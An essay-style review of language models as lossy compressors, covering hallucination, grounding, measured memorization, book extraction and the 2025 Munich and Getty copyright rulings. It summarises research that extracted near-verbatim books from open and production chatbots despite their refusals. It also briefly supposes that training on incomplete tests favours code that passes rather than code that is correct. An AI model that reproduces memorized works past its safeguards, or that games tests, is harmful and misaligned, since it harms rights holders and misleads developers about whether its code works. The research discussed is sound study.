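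Conklin and colleagues also emphasise that lossy compression depends on what someone wants to preserve. MP3 files leave out frequencies that people can't usually hear, so they are fine for music but useless for studying bat calls. In pre-training, the objective of predicting text determines what the model preserves. Post-training optimises a different score, so it need not keep code lengths short, and Conklin and colleagues describe it as editing the information that pre-training left. The compression view is therefore compatible with the claim that models serve a purpose, because which losses matter depends on a purpose, at least in the form of a training objective.

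Judging how well text has been compressed may require knowing the user's aim as well as the original text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot's reply usually has no single correct wording, unlike a compressed image, which deviates from a definite original. They therefore let a model shorten its replies before encoding them, which reduced the files to about 3% of their original size.

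In another of their experiments, a small model asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions and then tried again. Depending on the benchmark, it corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers that it had got wrong and the larger model had got right. The ten bits it received account for only part of the improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, the small model still corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, compared with 23% when the larger model answered them.

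### Why the errors look so sharp

Chiang's account doesn't explain why a model that has discarded most of its data often gives a precise wrong answer rather than a vague one or none. Guo and Li (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*.

Guo and Li consider facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, and a system that must estimate how likely it is that a given claim is one of the facts it has stored. True claims are rare among the plausible ones, and memory is limited. They prove that, under the usual log loss, the system uses its memory best by giving high confidence to every stored fact, exactly the same confidence to some false claims, and zero to the rest. The system can't distinguish those false claims from the facts it stored, just as the patch for 21.11 could not be distinguished from the patch for 14.13.

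A system that judges claims by answering only yes or no needs memory to reject the false ones. If it must accept every fact and may accept a share ε of the false claims, it needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. At a 1% share, that is 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of the share requires one more bit. If only one plausible claim in a million is true, a system with a 1% error rate still accepts about 10,000 falsehoods for every fact. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models trained further on book numbers.

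Earlier explanations of hallucination concentrated on facts missing from the training data, about which a model can only guess. Guo and Li exclude that cause by assuming that the system has encountered every fact. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, split the expected error into a part from facts the model has seen but stored only approximately and a part from facts it has never seen. A model could give the wrong year for a bridge's construction for either reason, but no amount of memory would prevent a wrong answer about the bridge's closure this morning, because the model has never seen that fact.

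The theorem supports Chiang's idea that invented answers are compression errors, but only for facts without a pattern. It has little bearing on mistakes in a proof. It also does not imply that false answers are unavoidable, because a developer can set the system to decline more often. The system will then also decline more questions whose answers it has stored.

### From documents to the world

The claim that a model is a compressed form of its training data can mean that it compresses the particular documents, the distribution they came from, or the process in the world that produced them. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

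Moving from a claim about the documents to one about the distribution assumes that the model has learned general patterns and not just stored its examples. A short code length for a training document can't establish this, because a model that had memorized the document would achieve it too. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% compression rate may partly reflect memorization, which other researchers have measured directly. Its results on images and speech are better evidence of a general ability. One also has to assume that the documents are a fair sample of the texts one wants to draw conclusions about, and developers make this less likely by filtering the training text.

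Inferring facts about the world from the distribution of texts requires a premise about how the texts were produced. Suppose an authority posts one notice every day about whether a bridge is open, and the bridge is open on 70% of days. Alternatively, suppose the bridge is open on seven days out of eight, and the authority posts one notice on each open day and three on each closed day. Every eight days it posts seven "open" notices and three "closed" ones, so the split is again 70% to 30%. Without their order or dates, the notices have the same code length in both cases, and even perfect compression would not reveal which case produced them. Someone could work out how often the bridge is open from the notices if they also knew the posting rule.

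Richer data can supply some of what is missing. If the closure notices in the second case were dated, they would come in threes, and a good compressor would exploit that. As with Chiang's calculator, describing a simple process that produced the data may be the shortest way to describe the data. Delétang and colleagues cite a theoretical version of this idea, the Solomonoff predictor, which combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program L bits long predicts the data well, the Solomonoff predictor needs at most L more bits than that program to encode the data, however long the data are.

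No real network is a Solomonoff predictor, so whether training finds the process that generated its data is an empirical question. Researchers study it by looking inside networks for structure that matches that process. The process behind a text also includes its author, so the shortest description of a thousand articles that repeat a myth will include the myth.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) calls large models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data and compares them to market prices and government statistics. A price condenses information about supply and demand into one number, which buyers can use without knowing the details. It can also omit something important, such as the damage from carbon emissions. The comparison makes it plausible that a lossy summary can be about the world. But statisticians publish their rules for calculating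 gross domestic product, so readers can find out what it covers, while nobody has comparable rules for how a language model weighs its training documents.

### The link between a sentence and its evidence

Matthew Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that compression destroys information about where a particular sentence came from. It preserves what recurs across many documents, such as the form of a citation and its usual place in an argument. But the connection between "Smith (2019)" and what Smith's paper reports belongs to one particular text, so in Kelly's view a model learns what citations look like without preserving their link to the evidence.

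Kelly distinguishes an accurate output from a grounded one, which results from a process that follows the evidence for the claim. He concludes that larger models will become more accurate and produce more convincing citations without becoming grounded, a limit he calls the "Grounding Ceiling". In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, he adds that ungrounded outputs lack the evidential connections that ordinarily make a representation accountable. Kriesel similarly considers the photocopiers' reused patches legally worthless even where the number happens to be right, because nobody can show from the scan what the original contained.

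The argument about recurrence is too strong. Thousands of documents connect Watson and Crick's 1953 paper with the double helix, so a model can learn that connection like any other recurring pattern. Kelly also appeals to Delétang and colleagues, but their compression is lossless, so it restores every citation exactly. He would reply that a learned association isn't enough, because a scholar has read the source and judged what it supports. That claim is about how a citation is produced; it no longer depends on compression and would apply equally to a student who had memorized a bibliography.

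The link between an output and its sources may also be partly recoverable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out that someone with access to both the model and its training data can trace an output back to individual source texts. Few users have that access, though, and a text that influenced an output need not be evidence for it, since it may have contributed only the phrasing.

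Systems that retrieve and cite sources are a harder test. They search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, and the model writes a reply with links to them. If the system finds this morning's notice and replies that the bridge is closed, a driver can open the notice and check. Kelly answers that the link comes from the retrieval component, which does not rely on compression, and that the ceiling still holds for the component that generates the text.

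Kelly is right that retrieval adds something the weights lack. Guo and Li similarly observe that memory is no longer the limiting factor once a system can consult external documents. But Kelly underestimates the generating component. Suppose an engineer changes "closed" to "open" in the retrieved notice and the reply changes accordingly. The network has then used the content of the evidence in its reply, which is at least part of what following the evidence means. If the reply stays the same, it cites the notice but doesn't depend on it.

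A link therefore doesn't guarantee grounding, and the search itself can go wrong, as the Glasgow philosophers pointed out about databases. But the link gives the driver a way to check, which she doesn't have when the same sentence comes from the weights alone.

Kelly's claim covers only this connection between an output and its evidence. He explicitly leaves open whether a model's internal states can refer to things in the world, and considers the claim compatible with the view that they do.

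## Whether a model's internal states can be about the world

A photocopied letter gets its meaning from the letter's writer, but nobody composed most of a chatbot's sentences before the model produced them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore look for a source of meaning inside the network. On their view, if a state of the network represents a bridge as open and helps to cause the output "the bridge is open", then that sentence is about the bridge, whether or not anyone reads it that way.

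A model's internal states are the numbers it computes while processing a text. For each token, it computes a vector, which is a list of numbers that each layer revises using the surrounding text. Unlike the model's weights, these states change from one text to the next. "The bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" produce different states, and the difference might be about a bridge or only about the words.

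### Two senses of "representation"

AI researchers routinely call a model's internal states "representations", but Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the word has two senses. In the functional sense, a representation is a mechanism inside a system that affects its behaviour or helps it reach a goal. In the relational sense, which is common in the philosophy of science, a model represents a target outside itself by resembling or corresponding to it. Internal states clearly affect what a network does, but this doesn't show that they stand for anything outside it.

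Duede thinks that deep learning models, which are networks with many layers, have targets in the world because people interpret the numbers that go in and come out as facts about something, such as an athlete's height and points per game. It is harder to say how much of the target the layers in between represent. In a simple regression equation, nearly every variable stands for some quantity in the target. By contrast, lattice gas models, which physicists have used to simulate fluids, put everything on a flat grid and advance time in jumps. They can represent the large-scale pattern of a flow, but anyone who took them for detailed pictures would form false beliefs about what fluids are made of. Duede considers deep learning models highly idealized too. He thinks they represent their targets, but he sees no good reason to believe that their individual units and weights represent parts of those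 targets.

That was a judgement about the evidence in March 2023. Duede argued that networks are too opaque for anyone to check directly what their parts correspond to, and researchers have since gathered a good deal of indirect evidence. His argument for an outside target also shows less about a language model than about a model of athletes. A language model's input and output numbers stand for tokens, so the same reasoning makes text the target. To conclude that its internal states are about bridges, one needs a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another.

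### Content from selection

Many philosophers in this debate use teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such theories as attempts to explain, usually in purely physical terms, how mental states can be about things. In a standard example, a frog snaps at a passing fly because the fly activates a certain state in its brain. But as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a bee may sometimes activate the same state. If the state were about whatever activates it, it would be about flies-or-bees, and the frog could never be mistaken.

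Teleosemantics uses a state's history to explain how it can misrepresent. Earlier frogs with this state survived because it helped them catch flies, so its function is to track flies. When a bee sets it off, the state misrepresents the bee as a fly. For a state to be about flies, then, it must carry information about flies, the frog must use that information, and selection must have favoured the state for carrying it.

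If this is right, a state can both serve a purpose and describe the world. The frog's state is about flies because of its function. Having a function isn't enough, since a heart's function is to pump blood and a heart isn't about anything. A state has content only if its function is to carry information, and its content depends on which information made it useful.

In a neural network, training takes the place of evolution. Internal states that help lower prediction error or raise reward tend to persist. On a teleosemantic account, a claim about what those states represent is therefore a claim about what training selected them for.

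### Words, beliefs or things

Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Its answers may seem sensible, but it connects the signal for "coconut" only with other signals, not with coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding difficulty for neural networks the vector grounding problem. Grounding here is the link between a representation and the thing it is about, whereas Kelly used "grounded" for a sentence that results from following the evidence.

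*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies teleosemantics and reaches a sceptical conclusion. It argues that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, redirects these states toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their annotations of outputs. The paper adds that, at least where understanding is concerned, a system can be competent in matters that concern the world without having states directed at the world. Routledge's compass, for comparison, responds only to magnetism but still helps people find north.

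An example from Williams shows why pre-training looks like selection for text. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A base model continues "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is now false, but it is still an excellent prediction of what people write, and pre-training measures only how well the model predicts text. Mallory similarly concludes, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, that the vectors one algorithm assigns to words describe the contexts in which those words appear.

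Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can still meet both the information condition and the selection condition. For the information condition, they point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and have learned about it from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Information reaches a model trained on people's writing in the same kind of way, with one more step. Williams sees a significant problem here, because people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby. This problem matters less for general facts, such as what coconuts are like, than for the state of a particular bridge today.

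The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine post-training in which human judges compare replies only for truthfulness. Internal states that carry information about the facts help produce the replies the judges prefer, so training favours these states because they carry that information. Tracking the facts becomes their function. They can still fail at it, so a model that sometimes hallucinates can have states about the world. Williams agrees that this kind of training changes what counts as success. For a model trained this way, the answer "Warsaw" would be a mistake once Poland's capital had moved.

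*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that fine-tuning is only more token prediction, on specialised data and sometimes with human feedback to determine the correct completion. This is a fair description of training on example answers but a poor one of training on a reward, where no document supplies the correct next token and the score usually depends on the whole reply.

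Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content, since the procedure is marginal and is not what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content has little to do with impressiveness, because simple animals have states with content. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they also observe that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what the models can do, so it is no longer so marginal.

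The objection about beliefs is more serious. Human raters prefer replies they believe to be true, so if they all wrongly think that a bridge opened in 1932, training favours "1932". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts the frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows, whatever anyone believes, with a language model, which gets its connection to the world from human raters. He concludes that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when applied to such models.

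But much human learning also passes through other people's beliefs. A pupil who learns about uranium from a textbook and a teacher's marks never checks her answers against uranium itself, yet we don't conclude that she has learned only about her teacher's opinions. Her marks depend on the facts, because if uranium had different properties, the textbook and the marks would eventually be different too. The comparison with a model is imperfect, since the pupil has handled other metals. Still, it suggests that what a model's states represent depends on how raters reach their verdicts. If a rater looks up the bridge's opening date in a record, the reward depends on the date itself. If the rater goes by what sounds plausible, the reward favours states that track what sounds plausible to such people. Those states may be about human beliefs, but that description doesn't fit all fine-tuning.

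Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. People can describe any situation in many ways, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situation and predicting the likely wording from it. Chiang makes a similar point about storing a calculator instead of a million sums. For example, if a text mentions that a bridge is closed, sentences about detours and late buses become more probable, and a state that tracks the closure helps to predict all of them. The purpose is still to predict text, but tracking the closure can be a means to that, as tracking flies is a means to the frog's survival.

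Their main evidence comes from a network trained on transcripts of a board game, and they expect the effect only in limited domains. If they are right about those domains, the ICML paper's conclusion about pre-trained models has exceptions. In ordinary text, however, a state that tracks a closed bridge is as useful for predicting a novel as a news report. The state may therefore be about the situation the text describes, which is part of the world only if the text is factual.

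### History or present use

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relying on history has a strange consequence. If an untrained network's random starting weights happened to match a fully trained model's, the network would respond to every prompt just as the trained model does, but its internal states would be about nothing, because no process had selected them.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's function depends on what people design, deploy or use it for, rather than on its training history. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is the chatbot's function, even if its training consisted only of predicting tokens. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if the engineers don't know how the component works. Roman builders, for example, wanted concrete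 that would withstand seawater. Certain minerals made it durable by forming tiny plate-like structures, and forming them was the minerals' function even though the builders knew nothing about the minerals.

On this account, the accidental twin would have states about the world as soon as someone used it to answer factual questions. The account also suits researchers who look inside networks to find out why a system fails at its present task, since they care less about what training favoured. But it makes content depend on the user. The same state in the same network could be about a real bridge when a driver asks for directions but not when a novelist asks for a scene. The account is close to Ruyant's norms of use, although he thinks those norms make texts the target. It also gives up one thing Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted, which is content that doesn't depend on what people do with the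 outputs.

### A test by structure

Williams starts from the way a map works. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to some part of the world if the relations among the states match the relations among the things in that part. In a rat's brain, for instance, certain cells are each active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for adjacent places are strongly connected to each other. Some models of route planning assume that the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short way to a goal.

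Such correspondences are easy to find, and most of them mean nothing. A pattern in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy by chance. Williams therefore adds two conditions. The system's processing must respond to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well these relations match those in the target. The match with the asteroids fails the second condition because it makes no difference to how well the frog does.

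Language models raise a special difficulty because their internal states may match the world only as a by-product of matching the statistics of text. Suppose that in a model's vectors for countries and capitals, the step from "France" to "Paris" resembles the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw". This pattern matches political geography, but the model may rely only on the statistics of text, since people often mention countries and their capitals together.

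Williams proposes testing cases where the facts about the world and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. An experimenter could adjust a model's internal states to match the actual capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the word statistics more closely, and compare how much each change improves performance. If matching the actual capitals improves it more, the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

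The experimenter must also decide what counts as better performance, which Williams bases on the model's training history. A base model succeeds when it gives high probability to the words that people write, while a model with post-training for truthfulness succeeds when its answers are true. Williams's test therefore needs an account of a model's purpose before it can show what the model represents. One experiment has shifted models' internal states toward or away from the true locations of cities, but it measured base models' performance by the truth of their answers. It also did not test the rival possibility that the internal states correspond to word statistics.

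A base model could still turn out to rely on real geography. Williams suggests that a network continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capitals and then change its answer to fit the writer's mistakes. The output would be false, but an accurate representation of the world would have helped produce it.

Millière and Buckner describe a way to investigate a model's errors. Their example is grammatical, but the same procedure would work for an error about whether a bridge is open. Suppose a prompt contains a notice that the bridge is closed, and the model replies that it is open. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether the bridge is open. If the probe gives "open", and changing the state until the probe gives "closed" also corrects the reply, the error probably came from an inaccurate internal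 state. If the probe already gave "closed", the fault probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in a later stage that biases replies towards welcome news. Millière and Buckner stress that such interventions show only what causes a reply. Calling the state inaccurate also requires a theory, such as teleosemantics, of what the state is supposed to track.

### When the reward checks the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss accuracy as human judges assess it. But the reward can instead depend on whether a program passes its tests. Code that crashes then earns nothing, however good it looks to a reader, much as a frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry. If an internal state helps to earn the reward by tracking how the code will behave, training favours it for doing so.

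This largely answers the objection that fine-tuning can only direct states toward human beliefs. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, but after that their opinion of the code doesn't affect the reward. Cojocariu would still object, because he holds that grounding comes from an organism's experience of the world, which no reward can supply. His disagreement is with teleosemantics itself, at least as an account of language models.

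Even on a teleosemantic account, a check connects internal states only to what it measures. For factual questions, an automatic check often compares the reply with an answer key. The key records what its compiler believed, so a false entry rewards a false reply. Forecasting whether a bridge will be open at noon could avoid this dependence on beliefs if a sensor on the barrier supplied the reward. States that track the tide or the shipping schedule would then persist because of how the bridge behaves.

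In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models whose training combines images, language and movement. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully on its surroundings. Merely attaching a finished language model to a robot's body would not have this effect, because it would not change what training had selected.

If a developer's tests cover only some inputs, code can pass them all and still fail in ordinary use. Training that rewards passing those tests may then favour internal states that track what passes over states that track whether the code is correct. The favoured states would still be about something in the world, but not what the developer wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more generally that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, because its training and conditions of success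 are so unlike ours.

A reward for true answers also doesn't show which internal states, if any, are about the world. The reward applies to whole replies, and a network might receive it in familiar cases by using word statistics that happen to give the right answer. The case for states about the world is stronger if the training included many questions whose common answer is wrong, such as what the capital of Australia is, and if interventions like the one Williams proposes show that the model's success depends on the actual capitals.

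## Measurements and court findings on stored training data

A trained network can store particular documents as well as general patterns. Chiang's comparison of a model to a blurry copy of the web depends on how much of the training data stays in the weights, a question the compression results left open. Researchers have since measured how much a network can store and recovered whole books from some models. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London each decided whether a model's weights were a copy of somebody's work.

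### Telling memorization from general knowledge

A model that outputs a sentence from its training text hasn't necessarily memorized it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training document that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that outputs the correct 31 digits may have stored them or calculated them. A suitable prompt can also make a language model output almost any text.

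They therefore define memorization through code length, the number of bits needed to store an item using a model's probabilities. They compare the model under study with a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the kind of data in question. The memorization of an item x is

mem(x) = −log₂ p_ref(x) − (−log₂ max{p_ref(x), p_model(x)})

The first term is the code length under the reference model. The second is the shorter of the code lengths under the reference model and the model under study. Suppose a notice about a bridge takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the model under study. The model under study has then memorized 50 bits of the notice. If encoding with it takes 210 bits instead, the result is zero, because the reference model, which captures general knowledge of such notices, predicts this one better.

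The result depends on the choice of reference model. One that predicts text about bridges poorly would make ordinary knowledge of bridges look like memorization. Random data avoid this problem because they contain no patterns to learn. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. A network can reduce the number of bits needed to encode the strings only by storing them.

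They trained small language models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on sets of such strings. The models memorized small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total number of stored bits rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 strings. Each weight took up 16 bits of computer memory, so the memorized data used less than a quarter of that space. Doubling the memory to 32 bits per weight raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

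### When capacity runs out

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. Because text has patterns, a model can get better at predicting it without storing it. With small training sets, the models mostly memorized. Their predictions of new text got worse as the training set approached the models' capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues theorize that a model without room for every item has to share information among items, and that this shared information also applies to new text.

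With very small training sets, a model that received 32 tokens from any training passage completed the rest correctly every time. With large sets, the success rate fell to nearly the rate for passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from general patterns. A short code for a training document does not by itself show whether the model learned the documents or the distribution behind them. These experiments make it more likely that the model learned the distribution, at least for an average document, provided the training set far exceeds the network's capacity and contains no duplicates.

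Current models exceed it by a wide margin. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

That is about 0.002 bits per training token. If a token takes up four bytes on average, the text fills about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity. Even compressed to 8.3% of its original size, the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, the text would need roughly 2.7 bits per token, over a thousand times what is available. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the measurement, since 8 billion weights is 400 times the size of the largest model in the random-string experiments. But the capacity estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than a thousand for such a model to store all of its training text exactly.

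We can infer little about any particular document from the average, though. A novel of 75,000 words has about 100,000 tokens, so at 2.7 bits per token it needs only 34 kilobytes. The same 3.6 gigabytes could hold around 100,000 such novels if the model stored nothing else. The model has to store a great deal else, but it clearly has room for some complete books. Which books it stores probably depends a good deal on repetition, because learning a passage that occurs a thousand times in the training text lowers the prediction error far more than learning one that occurs once.

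### Recovering books

In American copyright cases, authors have called language models giant copying machines, while technology companies have answered that models contain only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested both descriptions in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They used 14 models whose weights anyone can download and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training.

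For each book, the researchers took 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. That is a demanding threshold because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time, and reaching 0.1% takes an average of about 87% per token. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable to a model that hasn't memorized it. For one quotation from *Gatsby*, a version of Meta's Llama 1 reached 35%, so about one attempt in three would reproduce it word for word.

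As far as this method could detect, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, also from Meta, which had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. When Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter book and switched off the randomness in decoding, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

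Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders can't inspect their probabilities and developers train them to refuse such requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues still recovered long stretches of the same book from models released in 2025. They extracted 95.8% of it near-verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they store, because the researchers used different settings for each and GPT-4.1 refused to continue. A refusal comes from post-training or a filter around the model, so the book may still be in the weights.

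### What a recovered text proves

In a paper that Cooper and colleagues quote, A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that any text extractable from a model must be encoded in its weights: "There is nowhere else it could be." This is hard to dispute for a whole novel. A prompt of a few words carries perhaps a hundred bits, while even a well-compressed novel takes hundreds of thousands. The decoding procedure contains no information about the novel, so the rest must come from the weights. The argument is weaker for a short or formulaic passage, because the model might generate it from general patterns without having stored it, as it might the digits of 2¹⁰⁰.

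Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that a model containing a memorized work meets the technical definition of a "copy" in the US Copyright Act, and that this can be true even if nobody has a practical way to extract the work. This doesn't make the model a copy of everything in its training data. They want claims about extraction to specify the probability that a model produces a particular memorized output from a particular input. That leaves open how the law should treat a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts.

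Extraction can therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that a model stores some items, but it can't show that the model stores the rest of its training data. Harry Potter is unrepresentative because the web is full of quotations from it and probably of pirated copies. The capacity estimate also rules out exact storage of all the training data.

A failed extraction is also inconclusive, because the model may need a different prompt or may store the passage too weakly to reproduce it. In some experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell quite reliably whether a passage had been in the training set, even though they could not extract any passages. Their membership test fails for the average passage once the training set is large enough, so it offers little help with current models.

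Memorized passages are an exception to the rule that a single output is poor evidence about the training data. If a model reproduces a page of *Harry Potter* word for word, its training text almost certainly included that page. But the copy is evidence only about the document, and if a model had memorized a false bridge notice, a perfect copy of it would also be false.

### Copied pictures and new ones

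Image generators can memorize training data too. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, published in 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues picked the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. They found near-copies of 109 training images, about 0.03% of the sample. This rate can't be applied to the whole training set, because they chose the images most likely to have been memorized. It isn't an upper limit either, since other prompts might have recovered other images.

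It is less obvious why image generators produce anything new. During training, a diffusion model receives a noisy picture y and learns to estimate the clean one. If the training set consists of the pictures x₁, …, xₙ and the noise has strength σ, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of those pictures:

x̂(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

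The training pictures closest to y get the most weight. As the noise shrinks, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the process ends at a training picture. A network that met its training objective perfectly could therefore only copy, and actual networks produce new pictures because they fall short of that objective in some systematic way.

In their 2024 paper *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli worked out one way a diffusion model can make new pictures from its training data. They studied networks that decide how to change each pixel by looking only at a patch around it, and that apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best such a network can do is compare that patch with patches from anywhere in any training picture. Neighbouring parts of the new picture may then follow different originals, producing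 a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. The number of possible mosaics is enormous, so nearly all of them are new.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this into a formula that needs no training and compared its images with those that small trained networks produced from the same noise. The formula typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation between pixels. It may also explain why image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers. Each finger looks right next to its neighbour, but a small patch of the image doesn't show how many fingers the hand has.

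For these networks, Stalder's description of generated content as variations on patterns in data is almost literally correct. The agreement was weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Stable Diffusion uses attention, so the mosaic account only partly covers it. A mosaic of patches can still be a good or poor likeness of something, as a police artist's composite face can.

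Image generators also avoid simply copying because their developers stop training early enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Tony Bonnaire and colleagues showed that their networks began to produce good pictures after roughly the same amount of training, however many images the training set contained. Copying began later, after an amount of training that grew in proportion to the number of images. Duplicates shorten this delay, because a network trains on a picture that occurs a hundred times in the training set a hundred times as often as on one that occurs once.

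An earlier experiment suggests what a network has learned before it starts to copy. In 2023 Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on sets of face photographs with no picture in common. Each network reproduced faces from its own set when the sets were small, but with 100,000 photographs each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. Neither could have copied a photograph that only the other had trained on, so the face must reflect what the two sets shared. This is good evidence that an image generator can learn a distribution and not only examples, at least for faces, which are all much alike.

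### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German rights society for songwriters and music publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had been trained on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and had received recognisable though altered versions. They had made sure that the chatbot did not search the web, since lyrics taken from a web page would not have been evidence of what the models' weights contained.

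The Munich Regional Court decided largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), defines a reproduction in German law as any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. EU law likewise covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court had to decide whether the model contained the lyrics and, if so, whether their presence there met this definition.

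On the first question, the judges compared the lyrics with the outputs. Citing Cooper and Grimmelmann, the court found the texts too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence. OpenAI objected that users can provoke an output, and demonstrated it with a riddle. Thirteen small tasks, such as working out six times six and giving another word for "without breath", produced thirteen answers that together made up lines from two of the songs. The court found that this supported GEMA, because the riddle needed elaborate steering while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title. In terms of code length, the riddle prompt contained most of the information about the lyrics, so the weights had to contribute little, whereas a song title doesn't contain the lyrics.

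LG München I held that it doesn't matter how a model stores a text. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect relations and patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that nobody could point to a separate data set inside them containing a song. The judges replied that lossy MP3 files count as reproductions, and that some JPEG files also scatter the information about a picture. They found it enough that the model could generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

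OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns and trends. The court accepted that the exception covers copies developers make when they assemble training data, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the model, because those copies no longer serve the analysis. OpenAI had described the reproduction of training data as a rare and unwanted bug. Both the court and OpenAI treated memorization as outside the developer's aim, even though storing a frequently repeated lyric serves the training objective.

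Legal scholars disagree about the ruling. In slides on its reception, Förster (2026) reports that Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that a model is not a copy in the technical sense because its parameters represent no particular work. Peukert is right about the parameters taken together, which also encode grammar, facts and many other texts. But if a short question is enough to make the model output the lyrics of "Atemlos", its weights must hold some information about them. The court needed to find only that the lyrics were stored, which doesn't require the parameters to represent them.

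### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for using millions of its pictures in training. Getty dropped the training claim before the judgment because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), decided on 4 November, the High Court of Justice partly upheld a trade mark claim over imitations of Getty's watermark.

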